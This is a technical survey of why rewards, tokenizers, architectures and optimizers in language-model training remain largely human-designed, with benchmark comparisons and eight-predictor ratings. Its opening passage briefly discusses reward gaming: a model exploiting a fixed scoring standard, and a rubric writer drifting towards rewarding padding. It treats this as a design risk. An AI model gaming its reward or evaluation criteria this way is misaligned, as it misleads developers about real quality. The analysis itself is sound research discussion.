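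EvoLM's assumption about recent answers seems the weakest of these anchors. If training started to reward padding, recent answers would contain more of it, and the rubric writer would get more reward for criteria that favoured padding. EvoRubric's frozen checker is more independent, but it agreed with human annotators on only 78.5% of criteria. Even with the checker, the share of invalid criteria grew from 1% after the first pass through the training data to 5% after the fourth.

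Developers have to balance the risk that a model will exploit a fixed standard against the risk that a changing one will drift away from what people want. Changing the criteria while keeping a separate anchor reduces both risks, but it doesn't correct the anchor's own mistakes.

### Rating rewards and rubrics on the eight predictors

Writing a scoring rule and choosing its anchor are different jobs, so the table rates separately how far each predictor favours learning them.

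| Predictor | Writing reward code or criteria | Choosing the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Partly: developers can test the trained model, but judges make mistakes | No: measuring success already requires a standard |
| Path for credit | Mostly: a system can quickly see whether a criterion separates answers, but not its effect on a long training run | No: an error in the anchor also affects the scores that should reveal it |
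| Data | Yes: models can generate unlimited answers and criteria | Partly: expert answers and preferences exist for some subjects |
| Number of uses | Yes: one training run applies criteria to a huge number of answers | No: developers seldom change the standard |
| Gap at equal compute | Mostly: evolving rubrics beat fixed ones, but the comparisons didn't match compute | Does not apply |
| Compensates for a model's weakness | Partly: rubrics help small judges most, so better judges may need less detail | No: a better model still needs a goal |
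| Outside dependence | Yes: usually only the training system reads the criteria | Partly: a new standard makes results harder to compare |
| Tolerable failures | Partly: developers can discard a bad run if they notice the problem | No: a bad standard can make a harmful change look like progress |

Expert-written rubrics for individual questions will probably be the first to be replaced by learned ones, because models already write comparable rubrics when they have reference answers. Automatic checkers for mathematics and code are likely to last longer because they take little compute to run and are hard to fool. For open-ended tasks, developers may need fewer human judgements, as DeepSeek did when it trained its main model to grade answers. However, a small set of reliable human judgements becomes more valuable as more of the reward depends on it.

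## Why do language models still use a fixed tokenizer?

Language models still use a fixed tokenizer mainly because it saves a lot of computation. Some learned replacements save about as much, but they are newer, often run more slowly in practice, and don't fit developers' existing software and trained models. Developers still fix the tokenizer before training begins, although a scoring rubric can now change while a model trains.

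### Byte-pair encoding

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. BPE starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text.

Suppose the sample contains only the words "sing", "singer", "ring" and "rings", and a fixed rule breaks ties:

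| Merge | Count | New token | The sample afterwards | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | s·i·n·g, s·i·n·g·e·r, r·i·n·g, r·i·n·g·s | 19 |
| i + n | 4 | in | s·in·g, s·in·g·e·r, r·in·g, r·in·g·s | 15 |
| in + g | 4 | ing | s·ing, s·ing·e·r, r·ing, r·ing·s | 11 |
| s + ing | 2 | sing | sing, sing·e·r, r·ing, r·ing·s | 9 |
| r + ing | 2 | ring | sing, sing·e·r, ring, ring·s | 7 |

The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. "Spring" becomes s·p·ring. "Sing" is now one token, but "sign" stays as four even though it has the same letters. The model receives only the tokens' numbers, so nothing in its input shows that the two words share letters.

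Data therefore determines the vocabulary only through pair counts, not through how well a model performs with it. People choose the merging procedure, the vocabulary size, the sample and the rules for splitting text before merging. The splitting rules involve trade-offs. In *TokEval* (2026), a tokenizer that grouped digits from the right scored 1.000 on a measure of digit grouping and 0.545 on alignment with the structure of code. One that split text at punctuation scored 0.662 on digit grouping and 1.000 on code alignment.

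The vocabulary is frozen once training starts. Each token has its own learned vector, and gradient updates can change the vectors but not the merges that define the tokens. Many developers also reuse an existing tokenizer for a new model. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) describes this as a common default, and DeepSeek did it for V4.

A fixed tokenizer causes some odd errors. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that ends with "Hello Wor". In training, "World" would have been a single token, so the token "Wor" is evidence that "ld" does not come next. The model may therefore fail to finish an obvious word.

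### What the tokenizer saves

A token contains about four bytes of typical English text, so a model that processes one byte at a time has about four times as many positions to handle. Most of the computation grows about fourfold, and the part of attention that compares every position with every other grows about sixteenfold.

A byte model processes more positions than a token model for the same text, so with a fixed amount of compute it must be smaller or train on less text. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on similar amounts of text, each using about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The token model had 717 million parameters, but the byte model could have only 180 million. On seven reasoning tasks, the token model averaged 46.2% and the byte model 41.7%.

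### Grouping bytes inside the model

Several newer designs avoid most of this extra computation by grouping bytes inside the network. A small encoder processes every byte, a large main network processes one vector for each group, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The designs differ mainly in how they determine where a group ends.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) from Meta uses a separate model with 100 million parameters to estimate how hard each byte is to predict. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2025), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, measure this with entropy:

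$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability that the next byte is v. If the small model is certain, H is 0. If it considers four bytes equally likely, H is 2 bits. After a "q" in English, the next letter is nearly always "u", so it joins the same group, called a patch. After a space, many letters are possible, so a new patch usually begins. The large network therefore runs more often where the text is hard to predict. People still set the threshold, which controls the average patch size.

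Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a token-based model with Llama 3's design on about the same amount of text, with matched compute. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for the token model. On CUTE, a set of spelling and word-manipulation tasks, BLT scored 54.1% and the token model 27.5%. BLT could also use up to 50% less computation to generate text when its patches averaged eight bytes, though its benchmark scores were somewhat lower.

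BLT's small model trains separately from the main one. H-Net goes further and learns its boundaries together with everything else. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compare learned vectors for neighbouring bytes, using the same cosine similarity that search software uses to compare texts:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right)$$

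Here q and k come from the encoder's vectors for the current and previous byte. A new chunk starts when p is at least 0.5. Normally, no gradient passes through a yes-or-no decision like this, so H-Net also blends each chunk's output with the previous one, in proportions that depend on p. A small change in p then changes the loss slightly, so training can adjust the boundaries.

Without a constraint, a model that learns its own chunk boundaries can put nearly every byte in its own chunk or make the chunks far too long. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the average chunk length towards a target they chose, such as six bytes. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) replaces this target with one that rises on a schedule during training. People still set the schedule's start, end, warm-up period,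 threshold and growth rate by hand, so learning the boundaries has so far created new settings to tune.

An H-Net with two levels of chunks averaged 58.2% on seven tasks, compared with 55.5% for a 1.3-billion-parameter token model with matched compute and data. A one-level version averaged 56.2%. But the same architecture scored 57.1% when it started a new chunk at spaces and similar characters, so much of the gain on English came from processing text in chunks rather than from learning where to split it. Learned boundaries helped more in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. On a Chinese reasoning test, the token model scored 59.9%, compared with 62.9% for the version that split at space-like characters and 66.3% for the two-level H-Net.

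H-Net's developers had not tested it at larger sizes, and it took up to twice as long to train as a standard model. Cartesia, where two of the three developers worked, has since scaled it up. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, from October 2026, reports that a newer H-Net used a tenth of the compute and data to match an open 3-billion-parameter Transformer. Because the comparison is with an existing model, better training text could explain part of that large gap.

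### Converting a model that already exists

Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that such results had not changed what companies do because researchers usually train a byte model from scratch and compare it with a token model trained the same way. Meanwhile, the best token models improve through better data and later training stages, which a small byte project lacks the resources to reproduce.

*Introducing Bolmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes converting a finished model in two stages. The researchers first froze Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a new encoder, decoder and boundary predictor around it to imitate the original, using 9.8 billion tokens' worth of text. They then trained the whole system on another 39.3 billion. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. The boundary predictor uses a little of the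 text that follows a possible boundary, as BPE does when it splits a word.

Bolmo came close to Olmo 3 on most tasks and generated about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3. On character tasks, Bolmo scored 78.1 and Olmo 3 scored 54.3, according to 何 (2026) in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*. Ai2 had added some character exercises to Bolmo's training data, so part of this gain may come from practice rather than the switch to bytes.

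The conversion also let Bolmo reuse the training that taught Olmo 3 to follow instructions. Ai2 took the change this training made to Olmo 3's weights and added it to Bolmo's. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. Ai2 warns that this shortcut may not work for every family of models.

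The research has since appeared in *Nature* and also covers versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3. The converted models were slightly worse at writing working code on the first attempt, and the largest had about 8 billion parameters. Conversion greatly reduces the compute needed to try a byte model, but it starts from a trained token model, so the process still needs a tokenizer.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's predictions, could also help. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and storing a probability for each one at every position takes a lot of space, so developers usually keep only the most likely. A byte has only 256 possible values. *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了* (henry, 2026) describes research from Meta and the University of Washington that converts the larger model's predictions to bytes. The researchers' scaling law predicts that byte-level distillation will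 overtake token-level distillation as compute grows, with a ceiling 4 percentage points higher.

### Plain byte models

An ordinary Transformer can also be given raw bytes with no mechanism for grouping them. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) compared such models with token models on bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

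At equal numbers of parameters, the byte models did better. At equal compute, the token models did better at every budget. The results on CUTE show how much bytes help with spelling when parameters are equal:

| Parameters | Token model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.89% | 99.19% |
| 1 billion | 76.44% | 99.56% |
| 3 billion | 80.83% | 99.93% |

The smallest byte model beat the largest token model by 18 points, so extra computation probably doesn't fully explain this result. Extra computation explains much more of the byte models' advantage in general language modelling. When Wang and colleagues ran the token models' layers four times, most of the gap in bits per byte closed, and the token models then answered questions better than the standard byte models.

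Plain byte models also seem to learn a kind of tokenization. When the 1-billion-parameter model copied text without spaces, its middle layers attended mainly to a few positions near the ends of words. Wang and colleagues made seven of its 28 layers process a sequence about a quarter as long, without retraining, and performance stayed close to normal. The same change badly damaged the token model. Training had moved part of the tokenizer's function into the byte model's weights, which is absorption, but the other layers still had to process every byte.

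Generating one byte at a time may slow a model less than it appears to, because a small model can draft several bytes for the large one to check together. In a simulation, the large byte model accepted 9.527 bytes per check, and the large token model accepted the equivalent of 9.523 bytes.

### Three kinds of fair comparison

Lee and colleagues' study, from May 2026, suggests that the gap between byte models and token models at equal compute shrinks as models grow. Their plain byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as the token models to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. If this trend continues, the two would be equal at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, though that is more than six times the largest budget tested, 2 × 10²¹. This estimate applies only to models that write from left to right, and the estimate for models that fill in masked text in any order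 was about 4 × 10²⁶.

Lee and colleagues' byte models also did slightly worse than token models on reasoning tasks (44.2% against 46.2%) when both had 717 million parameters and the same training text. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result at equal parameter counts. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues helped their byte models, but not their token models, with extra vectors for common byte sequences and a training method that averages neighbouring bytes.

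Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) took a third approach in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. They trained a token model and a byte model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with compute within about 2%. The token model was ahead in bits per byte by 4.9% on ordinary text, 6.1% on mathematics and 9.3% on code. It also recalled more facts, while the byte model did better on character tasks (53.7% against 40.0%). They trained each model only once, and the byte model used fixed groups of four bytes, which Hwang and colleagues had found much worse than groups that depend on the text.

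| Study | How the model groups bytes | Largest model | Result with compute matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Predictability | 8 billion parameters | Bytes ahead, 61.1% to 60.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Learned boundaries | Matched to a 1.3-billion token model | Bytes ahead, 58.2% to 55.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | None | 1.2 billion | Tokens ahead, by less at larger budgets |
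| Wang and colleagues | None | 3 billion, in separate tests | Tokens ahead at every budget |
| Maliyawala and Lisal | Every four bytes | 350 million | Tokens ahead by 5.2% overall in bits per byte |

The studies mostly agree once we account for how each byte model groups text. Byte models that group text by content have matched or beaten token models, while the others have done worse than token models. But the favourable results come from teams promoting new byte architectures, who had more reason to tune their own models than the baselines. A larger test by a neutral group would be more convincing.

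### Why bits per byte is disputed

Researchers can't compare the loss per token between models with different tokenizers, because the tokens differ in length. Bits per byte is meant to solve this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, November 2026) showed that bits per byte still favours some tokenizers. An untrained byte model that gives all 256 options the same probability needs 8 bits for each byte. An untrained model that does the same with 65,536 tokens needs 16 bits for each token, or 4 bits per byte if its tokens average four bytes. The second model scores twice as well, although neither has learned anything.

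For untrained models, the best score came with a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 in Hindi and about 117,000 in Russian. These results don't show how much of the head start remains after training. Hwang and colleagues also point out a small bias against token models. The usual calculation counts only one way of splitting a text into tokens, although the model gives some probability to others.

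A more practical problem is that bits per byte is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network from *TokEval*, each with a different tokenizer. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores was between −0.30 and +0.02 on four benchmarks, whereas the correlation for a measure that reliably tracked ability would be close to −1. They also proved that no measure can at once give the best score only to the true distribution, treat identical predictions equally, and give all untrained models the same score.

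How researchers divide the test text can reverse the result of a comparison between token and byte models. On code, Maliyawala and Lisal's token model scored 0.600 bits per byte and their byte model scored 0.656 (lower is better) when both had the same context. When they gave the token model longer passages than it had trained on, its score worsened to 0.843, and the byte model appeared to be better.

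Small experiments don't settle which tokenizer is best either. *TokEval* found that about one in eight pairs of tokenizers switched order between models with 596 million and 1.27 billion parameters. Developers who are unsure whether a small gain will hold at a larger scale have a good reason to keep their current tokenizer.

### Software, prices and existing models

A model without a tokenizer may run slower than a tokenized one even when both use the same number of operations. Pagnoni and colleagues note that existing Transformer software is highly optimized for tokenizers, so BLT may take longer to run than its operation count suggests. Grouping bytes by content also makes scheduling harder, because a server usually processes many requests together, and at any moment some H-Net requests need the main network while others don't.

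Tokenization takes little compute compared with the rest of a model's work, though heavy use can make it a bottleneck (Zucker, 2026, *tokenizers v1*). Hugging Face responded by measuring and improving its tokenizer software, which removes one reason to replace the tokenizer.

Companies also charge by the token and state context limits in tokens, which makes changing the tokenizer inconvenient but not impossible. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer that turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens, so input text that used to cost $5 could now cost up to $6.75. Anthropic said the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text, and total token use still fell on an internal coding evaluation. It advised customers to measure the effect on their own traffic.

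Anthropic was therefore willing to disrupt its customers' budgets for a better tokenizer, but it kept using one. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said in October that byte models had not yet become a viable alternative in practice, and there has been no sign of a frontier release without a tokenizer since.

The benefits of replacing the tokenizer may also be too narrow to justify the work. Better spelling matters for some tasks, but an agent can count or reverse letters by running a short program. The gains for Chinese and other languages that current tokenizers handle poorly look more valuable, though a developer can get some of those gains by training a better BPE vocabulary.

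Even a byte model has a hand-designed input. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that UTF-8, the standard that assigns bytes to characters, is a kind of tokenizer with 256 tokens. Alqahtani and colleagues note that byte models move the design problem to other places, such as the encoder and the rules for grouping bytes.

### Rating the tokenizer on the eight predictors

| Predictor | Situation in late 2026 | Favours learning? |
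|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Tests are quick, but bits per byte and benchmark scores often disagree | Partly |
| Path for credit | Gradients can train H-Net's boundaries but can't reach BPE's merges | Mostly |
| Data | Any text will do, without labels | Yes |
| Number of uses | Every training step and every request | Yes |
| Gap at equal compute | Content-based groups match or beat tokens up to 8 billion parameters; plain bytes lose; existing software favours tokens | Mixed |
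| Compensates for a model's weakness | The tokenizer makes up for the cost of long sequences, which a more capable model doesn't remove | Partly |
| Outside dependence | Serving software, prices and trained weights all assume tokens | No |
| Tolerable failures | A badly placed boundary does little harm, and developers can test for it before release | Yes |

Plentiful data, frequent use and tolerable failures have favoured replacing the tokenizer with a learned component for years, as they favoured learning in Google's translation service, so they don't help predict when the change would happen. A more useful sign would be a comparison of the two approaches on a model much larger than 8 billion parameters, measuring running time as well as the number of operations. A company could probably do this most easily by converting a model it has already trained.

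A forecast about the tokenizer should specify what the model receives as input. Pricing isn't reliable evidence of this, because a company could switch its model to byte input and still charge by the token, or keep BPE and start charging by the character.

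## Why have learned architectures and optimizers not displaced human designs?

Researchers usually have enough compute to learn an architecture or an optimizer only on small models, and the results have seldom been clearly better than human designs on large ones. People therefore still design both, after about ten years of attempts to automate the job. A forecaster in 2016 could easily have expected otherwise, because training loss is quick to compute and fairly trustworthy, and researchers can create as many small training problems as they like.

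### How architecture search works

A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, how many there are, and how they connect. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture. It needs a search space of allowed designs, a method for choosing the next design to try, and a way to score each design, usually by training it briefly.

If a network has ten positions and each can hold any of five operations, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible designs. Training each one for an hour on a single GPU would take over 1,100 years, so in practice researchers try a small sample and rely on short training runs.

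*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an early system that trained one network to propose designs for another. Its designs were competitive with human ones, but the search required a very large amount of computation. Later methods required much less, for example by training one big network that contains every candidate as a part.

### Why the searches disappointed

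People still designed the search spaces by hand. Jeong and colleagues point out that most later research used spaces built from convolutions for classifying images. Searching such a space could not have produced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, because attention wasn't among the options. One project avoided a predefined space by assembling models from basic mathematical operations, but this required a prohibitive amount of computation.

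A well-drawn space also left the search method with little to do. Around 2019, researchers found that picking designs at random from popular spaces often worked about as well as the sophisticated methods. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If 5% of the designs in a space are as good as the one a clever search would find, the chance that 60 random picks include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

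Much of the credit for the good results therefore belonged to the people who had drawn the space.

Judging designs by short training runs was another weakness. A design can win a short run because it learns quickly at first, but early speed is a poor predictor of performance in a run a thousand times longer. The winner may also have been lucky, as in the searches over agent scaffolds.

### Adam and Muon

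The best-known optimizer, Adam, dates from 2014. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

(This leaves out a correction that matters mainly early in training.) People choose β₁, β₂, the learning rate η and the small number ε, which prevents division by zero. A weight moves by about η at each step if its gradients keep the same sign, but hardly moves if they keep changing sign, because m stays close to zero. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

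Adam has dominated for a decade, but it isn't optimal even on some simple problems. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adam symmetry theorem* that for one class of these problems, Adam converges to the right answer only if the data are symmetrically distributed. The error caused by asymmetric data is often smaller than the ordinary error from a finite run.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It replaces the running average of that matrix's gradients, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, with approximately UVᵀ. This keeps the directions of the update but makes them about equally strong, so directions that are weak in the gradient also have an effect.

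Dereich and colleagues looked up the optimizers of prominent language models, including the 28 highest-scoring ones on a popular index. Every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam or Muon. Several developers disclose nothing, so they could be using a learned optimizer without outsiders knowing.

Habit alone can't explain why learned optimizers failed to spread, because companies are evidently willing to change optimizers when a new one looks better. Muon was adopted quickly, and within two years developers such as DeepSeek were using it for most of the weights in very large models.

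But "better" depends on what a comparison holds equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained four small models with Muon and AdamW. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs when the optimizers were given equal data, but with equal training time, AdamW did 3–7% better on average loss over the run for the two language models. Muon's optimizer step took 56–70% of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW. This overhead can be much smaller on large models with better software, so the result doesn't count against Muon at the scale where companies use it.

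### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

A learned optimizer replaces the update formula with a small neural network. For each weight of the model in training, the network receives numbers such as the current gradient and its running averages, and outputs how far to move that weight. The optimizer's own weights, φ, come from meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, write the usual goal as

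$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L(\theta_t)\right]$$

where the optimizer with weights φ produces the model weights θ at each of T steps. In other words, researchers train many small models with the optimizer and adjust φ so that the average loss over those runs goes down. Gradients through thousands of training steps are very noisy, so they often make random changes to φ and compare the results instead. Each comparison needs at least part of a training run, which makes meta-training expensive.

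Google researchers made the largest attempt at a learned optimizer, VeLO, in 2022. They meta-trained it on thousands of tasks for 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. They reported that on half of their test tasks, it trained models at least four times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. VeLO was also supposed to need no tuning.

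An independent test by Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, was much less favourable to VeLO. It compared VeLO with five human-designed optimizers with default settings on four tasks from a standard benchmark, and VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047). VeLO also needed some tuning, because the user has to enter the planned number of steps. When Rezk and colleagues entered 75% of the allowed budget, VeLO reached the training target on an advertising task but missed it on a task with molecules. When they entered 100%, it missed the target on the advertising task and reached it on the molecules task.

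*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO also failed to generalize to models with more than about 600 million parameters. A faster optimizer would save the most money on such models, so VeLO had little chance of meeting the break-even condition.

### Celo2 and the return of hand-built parts

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2, a learned optimizer from February 2026, in only 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with the pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. Training was stable, and the loss was lower than with a tuned AdamW.

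The large jump in scale worked partly because people left less of the update to the learned network. Celo2's network sets the relative sizes of the changes to different weights, but a fixed rule then rescales the whole update to a standard size, and a person chooses the learning rate. The network was trained only on small runs, so without these controls it might output steps of the wrong size in a large one. On a 30-million-parameter language model, a simpler version of Celo2 reached a loss of 3.812 with the rescaling and 3.961 without it.

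The earlier Celo learned both its update rule and its step-size schedule. Meta-training took 24 GPU-hours. Celo beat 15 human-designed optimizers across a range of small tasks, but it didn't generalize to large ones. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this failure to the learned schedule.

Celo2 also borrows Muon's treatment of matrices, and leaves biases and similar weights to AdamW. One test on a 124-million-parameter language model compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in starting from its learned network's output instead of the running average of the gradients. The final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for Celo2, a difference too small to mean much. Celo2 with its default scaling did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.36785. At this model size, nearly all of Celo2's performance could therefore come from parts that people designed.

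Celo2 removes the old objection about compute, since almost any research group has access to 4.5 GPU-hours. But it lacks a comparison with Muon on a large model. It also uses more memory than Adam, about five numbers per model weight instead of three.

### DiscoRL and what followed

Reinforcement learning uses hand-designed formulas, such as GRPO's, to convert rewards into a training loss. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Nature*, 2025) replaced such a formula with a neural network and called the result DiscoRL.

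A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned from the same network. The network was then updated using a meta-gradient to improve the agents' performance. The agents also output extra predictions with no assigned meaning. After meta-training, some of these carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

The first version, meta-trained on 57 Atari games, beat human-designed rules on those games. It also performed well on two sets of environments that were new to it, which is stronger evidence because the researchers had developed it on the Atari games. They meta-trained a second version on all three sets and tested it on further games such as Sokoban, and performance improved as they added more varied environments. This was a big advance on the same group's earlier attempt, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues,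 2020), which meta-trained a rule on toy problems and described its Atari performance only as "non-trivial".

DeepMind released DiscoRL's code and the weights of its second version, so anyone can try it. So far there is no public sign that a developer has used it to train a leading language model. One likely reason is that DiscoRL's agents learned to play games from scratch, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and often gets a single reward at the end of a long answer. Meta-training a rule for that setting would require many reinforcement-learning runs on language models, which cost far more than runs on games.

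### Clune's 2019 forecast

DiscoRL resembles the "AI-generating algorithms" that Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019. Citing the same trend as Sutton, he suggested that the most successful path to general AI might be to learn how to produce it. His plan was to learn architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which they learn.

Seven years later, the first two parts have produced good research but, as far as outsiders can tell, not the leading models. Those came from what Clune called the manual approach, in which people design the pieces and combine them. The third part has done better, since models now generate many of their own training tasks. His forecast could still come true through a language model that reads the research literature and writes the next design as code, a route that was hardly available in 2019.

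### Language models as designers

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one such system, ASI-Arch, to improve DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that uses less compute. One language model proposes a design and writes the code, others fix bugs and analyse the results, and the system keeps a record to use in the next attempt.

ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. About 150 went on to a test at 340 million parameters, where 105 set new records for this type of model under the researchers' conditions. The researchers then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table compares these five with DeltaNet and Mamba2, the strongest human design in the test.

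| Design | Accuracy on benchmarks used in the search | Accuracy on new benchmarks | Training tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 5,063 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 4,476 |
| Average of the five AI-written designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 3,916 |

The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points across all the benchmarks, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. But the five together were only slightly ahead of Mamba2, and one of them scored below it overall. They were also slower. DeltaNet could have processed about 29% more tokens in the time an average AI-written design took to process its 15 billion, so a comparison at equal training time might well have erased the lead.

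Most of the ideas also came from people. Xu and colleagues gave the system a digest of about 100 research papers and had a language model classify the source of each design idea. It attributed 51.7% to the papers and 38.2% to the system's own experiments, and classified 10.1% as original. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of ideas were original. Those designs relied heavily on familiar components such as gates, which let a network learn how much of each signal to pass on. The search therefore left more of the network's behavior to be set by training, though the layout remained ordinary code.

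Genesys, a similar system, started from a broader set of architectures. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) report in *Language Modeling by Language Models* that it trained 1,062 new designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with fewer designs at each larger size. The best designs beat known architectures, including GPT-2 and Mamba2, on six of nine benchmarks. People still required every design to be a block that repeats through the network and outputs data in the same shape as its input.

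AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, uses a language model to design the search space, which people used to design themselves. The model first writes a complete network, then divides it into as many as 20 slots with up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional search then looks for the best combination of alternatives. AgentNAS beat published results on 11 of 17 small tasks, which range from heart signals to chess positions. The language model's first network had already beaten them on 10. The search helped most on one image task, where it cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%, and it didn't help on two others. The main results come from a single run per task.

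Researchers have used the same approach for learning rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rules represented by trained networks with rules that a language model wrote as code. It found that the language model could produce effective rules after relatively few trials, as long as it started from a good human-designed one. Such searches typically test tens of candidates. Google found the Lion optimizer in 2023 by evolving short programs, and a single search took 30,000 evaluations. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also has language models write the update rule, but keeps the network's architecture, the optimizer and the training loop fixed.

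### AlphaEvolve in production

The clearest production use is Google's AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of low-level code in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

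By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna, a customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and improve the model's quality.

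None of the uses Google lists for AlphaEvolve is a new architecture or optimizer for Gemini. The successes are mostly in code that engineers can test at full scale before they rely on it. They can time low-level code on the real chip in seconds and check that its output is correct, but an optimizer that does well in an hour-long test could still ruin a training run that lasts months. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's users also have to supply a starting algorithm and a scoring function, so people still decide what counts as an improvement.

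### Does this count as learning?

VeLO, Celo2 and DiscoRL are learned in the strict sense, while ASI-Arch, Genesys and AlphaEvolve search for designs. A new architecture written by a language model would still work if engineers deleted the model.

A formula, unlike a learned optimizer, needs no meta-training when someone changes it. Mathematicians can also prove things about it, as Dereich and colleagues did for Adam. If a language model writes the formula that succeeds Muon next year, the forecast that "AI will design optimizers" will have come true, even though learned optimizers will not have replaced formulas.

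### Rating architectures and optimizers on the eight predictors

Each entry begins with whether the predictor favours learning, in either the strict sense or through design search.

| Predictor | Architecture | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Mostly: loss and benchmarks are easy to compute, but small models can mislead | Mostly: training loss is trustworthy, but only a full-size run gives the final result |
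| Path for credit | Partly: most searches have to train each design separately | Partly: the signal through thousands of steps is noisy |
| Data | Partly: small runs are plentiful, large ones rare | Partly: small runs are plentiful, large ones rare |
| Number of uses | Yes: every training step and every request | Mostly: every training step, but a few huge runs matter most |
| Gap at equal compute | Unclear: AI-written designs led slightly at equal data but trained more slowly | Unclear: Celo2 about tied with Muon on a small model |
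| Compensates for a model's weakness | No: a more capable model still needs a layout | No: training always needs an update rule |
| Outside dependence | Partly: a new layout needs new training and serving software | Yes: a finished model runs without its optimizer |
| Tolerable failures | Partly: harmless in a small test, very expensive in a full-size run | Partly: harmless in a small test, very expensive in a full-size run |

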